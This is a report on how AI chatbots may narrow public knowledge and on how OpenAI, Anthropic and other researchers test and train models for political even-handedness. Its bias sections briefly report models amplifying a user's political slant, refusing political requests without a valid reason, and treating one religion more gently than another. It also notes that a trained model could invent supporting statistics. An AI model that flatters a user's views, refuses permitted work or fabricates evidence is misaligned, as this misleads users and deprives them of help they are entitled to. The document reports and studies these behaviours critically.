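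The distance between the curves is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After nine generations, it was 0.09 if AI cost the same as traditional study, 0.22 if AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it was half the price. Peterson reports that the 20% discount left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

### The assumptions behind the collapse

The result depends heavily on how much the AI source leaves out. Peterson's default setting removes more than 40% of the true curve, but the effect is minimal when the AI covers everything within two standard deviations. The five-fold increase in *D* from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that newer models might be closer to the milder setting, although a value of *D* can't be converted into a point on Peterson's curve.

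Peterson also asked four older models what philosophers say human well-being depends on. The answers concentrated on a few names, especially Aristotle. When the request included a region, such as China or the Islamic world, a measure of how evenly the answers covered the possible names rose from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 is perfectly even. The models could therefore produce much of the rarer material, but users had to know what to ask for.

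The generations matter even more, because without them public knowledge loses at most the ideas that the AI leaves out, and then stays stable. The range keeps shrinking only when each generation treats the previous one's knowledge as complete. Peterson compares this to AI systems that summarise other AI systems' summaries. Libraries and archives would slow the process, because people can still find forgotten arguments there.

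People in the simulation also can't tell which source left something out, except through their rewards. Later models change such assumptions, including *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* and a simulation by Collins and colleagues described in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026). In the Collins simulation, people can relearn something for themselves after copying from an AI system fails, and that ability was enough to change the outcome for the population.

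*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a similar danger that arises in a different way. In its model, people who study a problem of their own also add a little to what everybody knows. An AI agent that solves the problem for them removes the reason to study, so shared knowledge can shrink even if every recommendation is good. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how much people cut back their effort, which Acemoglu and his coauthors didn't measure. It also questions their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

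None of these simulations uses data on how people learn about politics. They show that collapse could happen under certain conditions, and they identify what to measure, such as how often people look beyond a generated answer.

### Whether more models would help

In a related process called model collapse, a model that trains repeatedly on generated text can lose rare material and reinforce its own errors. Hodel and West tested whether a variety of models slows this down in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025).

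Hodel and West split a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own part. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted original Wikipedia text not used in training.

A single model did best at first because it had all the data. It then deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best, and the best number of models kept rising when Hodel and West continued to 20 rounds. With a larger model, 16 copies did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round reduced the differences but did not change the pattern.

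Hodel and West's explanation is that text from one model can contain something another has lost, whereas a model trained only on its own output can't recover what it has lost. This depends on the models having learned different things to begin with and on generated text dominating the training data. In the experiment, at least 90% of the text after the first round was generated. The models had at most 355 million parameters, and the test measured how well they predicted Wikipedia text, not how many political arguments readers encounter.

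More chatbots on the market would not necessarily bring the same benefit. Hodel and West count 16 models as 16 sources because each was trained on different text, but the commercial models in IssueBench expressed nearly the same stance on most issues. Unequal use would reduce the variety further. If one chatbot answered 70% of all questions and three others answered 10% each, their Hill-Shannon diversity would be equivalent to about 2.6 equally used chatbots, even if the four had nothing in common.

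## Tests and training meant to make answers even-handed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the tests they use to check whether their models treat political questions fairly. OpenAI looks for slant in single answers, while Anthropic compares a model's answers to opposite requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, have used a similar comparison to train a model. The US government now requires the language models it buys to be neutral, so how each test defines neutrality has practical consequences.

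### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics come from American party platforms and from cultural disputes, such as those over parenting. Each topic has one neutral question, two liberal questions and two conservative ones. One question in each pair is mild and the other is emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

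The test scores each answer on five kinds of bias, shown here with invented examples about a carbon tax:

| Kind of bias | What counts against the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | It dismisses the user's viewpoint on political grounds | It puts the user's phrase "energy freedom" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | It repeats and amplifies the user's slant | "Yes, this tax is a shameless cash grab" |
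| Personal political expression | It presents an opinion as the model's own | "I think the tax is the right policy" |
| Asymmetric coverage | It favours one of several legitimate views when the user didn't ask for one side | It lists the benefits and omits the costs |
| Political refusal | It declines to answer without a valid reason | "I can't discuss tax policy" |

GPT-5 thinking, one of the four models tested, graded all the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero. All four models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The biased answers mostly expressed personal opinions, covered the sides unequally or amplified the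 user's political slant.

Charged liberal questions skewed the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. The difference may come as much from the questions as from the models, because the liberal and conservative questions on a topic don't ask for the same thing. On the border, for example, the mild liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mild conservative one asks for the biggest costs of an open border.

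OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so it can't detect a slant that comes from the sites ChatGPT cites.

### Anthropic's paired requests

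Anthropic trains Claude towards written traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of the result that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair come from opposite political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. The tasks include persuasive essays, analysis and jokes.

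Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness, how often they acknowledged opposing perspectives, and how often the model refused. The even-handedness score is the share of pairs in which both answers engage with the request to a similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, and refused 5% of requests.

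A model could score 100% on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays for opposing sides. This standard is reasonable for a writing assistant, since people who ask for an argument usually want one. It is less useful for judging whether someone who asks an open question about a carbon tax, and reads only one answer, gets a balanced one.

The choice of grader made little difference to most results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The higher agreement between models could also mean that they miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that some disagreements arose because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

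Anthropic still uses the test, and its *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The models were tested without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chatbot. Most of the gain came from funny stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user. With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer show much improvement.

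### Covert bias

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by Phan, Kim and colleagues, defines covert political bias as unequal treatment of counterpart topics from the left and the right, which a reader usually can't detect from one answer. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity, but when given the same request about Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and offered to criticise specific doctrines and practices instead.

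The test has 50 pairs of topics, including socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. Prompts ask the model to describe each topic as good, bad, right and wrong, with five wordings of each request, such as "Argue that…" and "Tell me evidence that supports…". This produces 1,000 pairs of answers.

A judging model reads both answers in a pair and looks for differences in treatment, using a list of 38 techniques that includes selective facts, loaded words and unequal scepticism. It gives 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias and 2 for frequent or obvious bias. The average becomes a percentage called Sentiment Consistency, where a higher figure means less bias. If the conversion is a simple rescaling, a model that showed slight bias in every pair would score 50%.

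A second score, Helpfulness Consistency, penalises refusals, heavy hedging and unrequested counterarguments. The judge rates each answer separately and the score is the average, so it doesn't measure consistency, despite its name. A model that helped the left fully and the right not at all would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped everyone. Only a score near 100% rules out a large difference between the sides.

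### Different tests, different rankings

Phan and colleagues also tested several of the models that Anthropic had tested:

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 26.8% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 42.6% | 86.8% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the four models on Anthropic's test and first on the other two. The setup may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic tested Claude and Grok with their makers' standing instructions, and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The tests also measure different things. Anthropic's compares opposite positions on one issue, while the stricter test compares different subjects and checks for many more kinds of difference. Anthropic notes that adding dimensions makes any model less likely to pass.

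The outside results support OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o and o3 in framing. They don't support its ranking of the older two, because o3 beat GPT-4o on both of the stricter test's measures. GPT-5.5 then scored lower than GPT-5 on both measures, with 38.0% and 76.3%, so the progress OpenAI reported in 2025 had partly reversed on this test.

A good score on paired requests also doesn't guarantee a balanced answer to an open question. When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on newer models, GPT-5.5 scored 90%, the same as Claude Opus 4.7. But in the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments more often than any other model.

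### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. In this method, the model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They applied their left–right filter to the topics on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and built about 1,000 training prompts from those that passed.

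Half of the prompts ask how good or bad something is, such as a policy or politician, and reward direct answers backed by specific evidence. The other half say only "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant, under instructions not to make false claims. The judge places the new answer on a scale between the two and also rates its substance. The reward is the product of the two ratings:

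| Slant of the answer | No real evaluation | Some substance, empty conclusion | Substantive, with a real conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as a reference answer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Milder than a reference answer | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Midway between them | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Multiplying the ratings stops a model from earning a high reward by saying nothing. But it also gives a mildly slanted answer with a verdict a higher reward than a balanced answer that ends by calling the issue complex. The judge accepts qualified verdicts, but an answer that sets out both sides without reaching a verdict can earn nothing. This conflicts with reasonable pluralism, which leaves the choice between positions to the reader.

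| | Before training | After training | Best other model (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |

GPT-5.5 judged these results, while a different model was the judge in training, so the trained model's scores don't simply reflect fitting to the training judge's preferences. The trained model also came first under three other judges. The ranking of the commercial models varied more with the judge. GPT-5.5 came third of six on Sentiment Consistency when it judged itself and last when Gemini was the judge.

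The gains carried over to tests that the training hadn't used. The model's score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%. On a scale built from simulated politicians' preferences, its policy choices started on the Democratic side and moved about three eighths of the way to the centre. The experiment covers only one fairly small model, American topics and single exchanges. It also measures only text, so the training may have left partisan structure in the model's activations, as ordinary alignment training seems to.

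### What consistency costs

Training made the model much more useful by the paper's own measure, but that measure counts directness as usefulness, so it can't show whether users lost caveats they needed. Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy or general ability. This omission is serious because the training rewards named studies, statistics and quotations, and the judge's instructions don't include checking them. A small model could therefore learn to invent convincing details for both sides equally.

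Instructions alone had a clearer drawback. Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its chatbot, which tell it to end a one-sided argument with opposing views. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Some of that fall reflects a disagreement about what counts as neutral. Anthropic asks for the closing counterarguments to help the reader, while the judge penalises them if they take up much of the answer.

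### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025 President Trump had signed an executive order requiring language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

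*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must include both principles, and agencies can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Suppliers must provide basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for a model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired political prompts. The rules don't bind national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

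Supporters of such rules argue that public servants and the people they serve belong to every party, so a government shouldn't buy a tool that favours one, and that a government can specify what it wants like any other buyer. Without rules, a few companies would decide how government software describes political disputes, and officials might not know what those companies had chosen.

The main objection is that a government is a party to those disputes. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's description of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideological dogma. According to MeriTalk, the order's stated reason is that DEI leads to "the suppression or distortion of factual information". People disagree about whether DEI programmes are fair, so the government is taking a side in one dispute while demanding neutrality in general. Another administration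 could apply the same label to a different set of ideas. Companies that sell the same model to the government and the public might also change it for everyone to keep their government contracts.

The budget office's memo weakens this objection somewhat. In it, the office leaves out the reference to DEI, asks mostly for documents, and sets no passing score. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares the memo to how the government treats high-risk contracts.

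The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has since given officials more discretion. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), its October 2026 contract clause drops most of the language about ideological judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend their use at any time. A supplier that doesn't know the test has a reason to guess what officials dislike. Publishing the questions, and having people from both parties choose them, would make such guessing less likely.

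### When opposite requests deserve different answers

Paired tests assume that opposite requests deserve equally good answers. This assumption is reasonable when the dispute is about values. Suppose one person asks for the case that people today should pay to protect people in the future, and another asks for the case against. Evidence can't settle that question, so if one gets a strong argument and the other a weak one, the difference is hard to defend.

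Hostility toward a religious minority doesn't justify GPT-5.5 giving a sweeping critique of one religion's doctrines and a narrower critique of the other's. A defender of its answers could say that Muslims are a small minority in the United States and more exposed to hostility than Christians. That is a reason to avoid attacks on Muslim believers, but a rule against attacking believers can protect Christians too.

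The assumption fails when the evidence favours one side. If one person asks for evidence that humans caused most of the recent warming and another for evidence that they didn't, an accurate model must give the first a stronger answer. Let *e* be the difference that the evidence justifies and *b* the difference that comes from bias. A paired test measures only the total:

*d* = *e* + *b*.

Suppose the evidence justifies a gap of 3 points (*e* = 3) and a model shows a gap of 4 (*d* = 4), so its bias is 1. Training it until *d* = 0 would give it a bias of −3, which is larger in magnitude and favours the weaker case. When the dispute is purely about values, *e* is 0 and the whole gap is bias.

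The test designers know about the risk of false balance. OpenAI penalises asymmetric coverage only where there are several legitimate viewpoints. Phan and colleagues list false balance among their 38 techniques, and the reference answers may not contain false claims, so the midpoint doesn't fall halfway between a truth and a falsehood. But Phan and colleagues' evaluation still gives full marks for symmetric treatment, and some of its pairs are poor matches. One pairs Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. Another pairs affirmative action, a policy, with meritocracy, an ideal that many supporters of the policy share.

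The two principles in the US rules conflict in the same way, because a truthful answer will sometimes help one party. A better rule would hold both sides to the same standards without requiring equal results. A grader could check the factual claims in each answer against the evidence, then compare only the arguments about values for depth and sympathy. Someone would still have to decide which claims are factual and which are about values, and partisans would dispute some of those decisions.

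### Balance and sameness

Adding the missing side to a one-sided answer gives its reader a wider range of arguments, but it could narrow the range that all readers see together. Suppose a model's answers about a carbon tax together contain ten equally common arguments, nine for and one against. After training, every answer gives the same three arguments for and the same three against. The balance has improved from 9:1 to 1:1, but Hill-Shannon diversity has fallen from 10 to 6.

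Several features of these efforts could narrow the political information people get. OpenAI wants a model's coverage to stay the same however the user slants the question, which would protect people from separate partisan accounts but also give them more similar answers. Consistency training rewards answers that fall between two reference answers, both written by Gemini, so it may do little to encourage arguments that Gemini left out of both. Anthropic and OpenAI both support shared industry standards. If every developer trained towards the same standard, people who switch chatbots might find even less variety than they do now.

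But a model could treat both sides equally without following a fixed template, choosing different arguments for a driver worried about fuel prices and an economist interested in trade. Developers could check for lost variety by counting the distinct arguments on each side before and after training. None of these three evaluations includes such a count.
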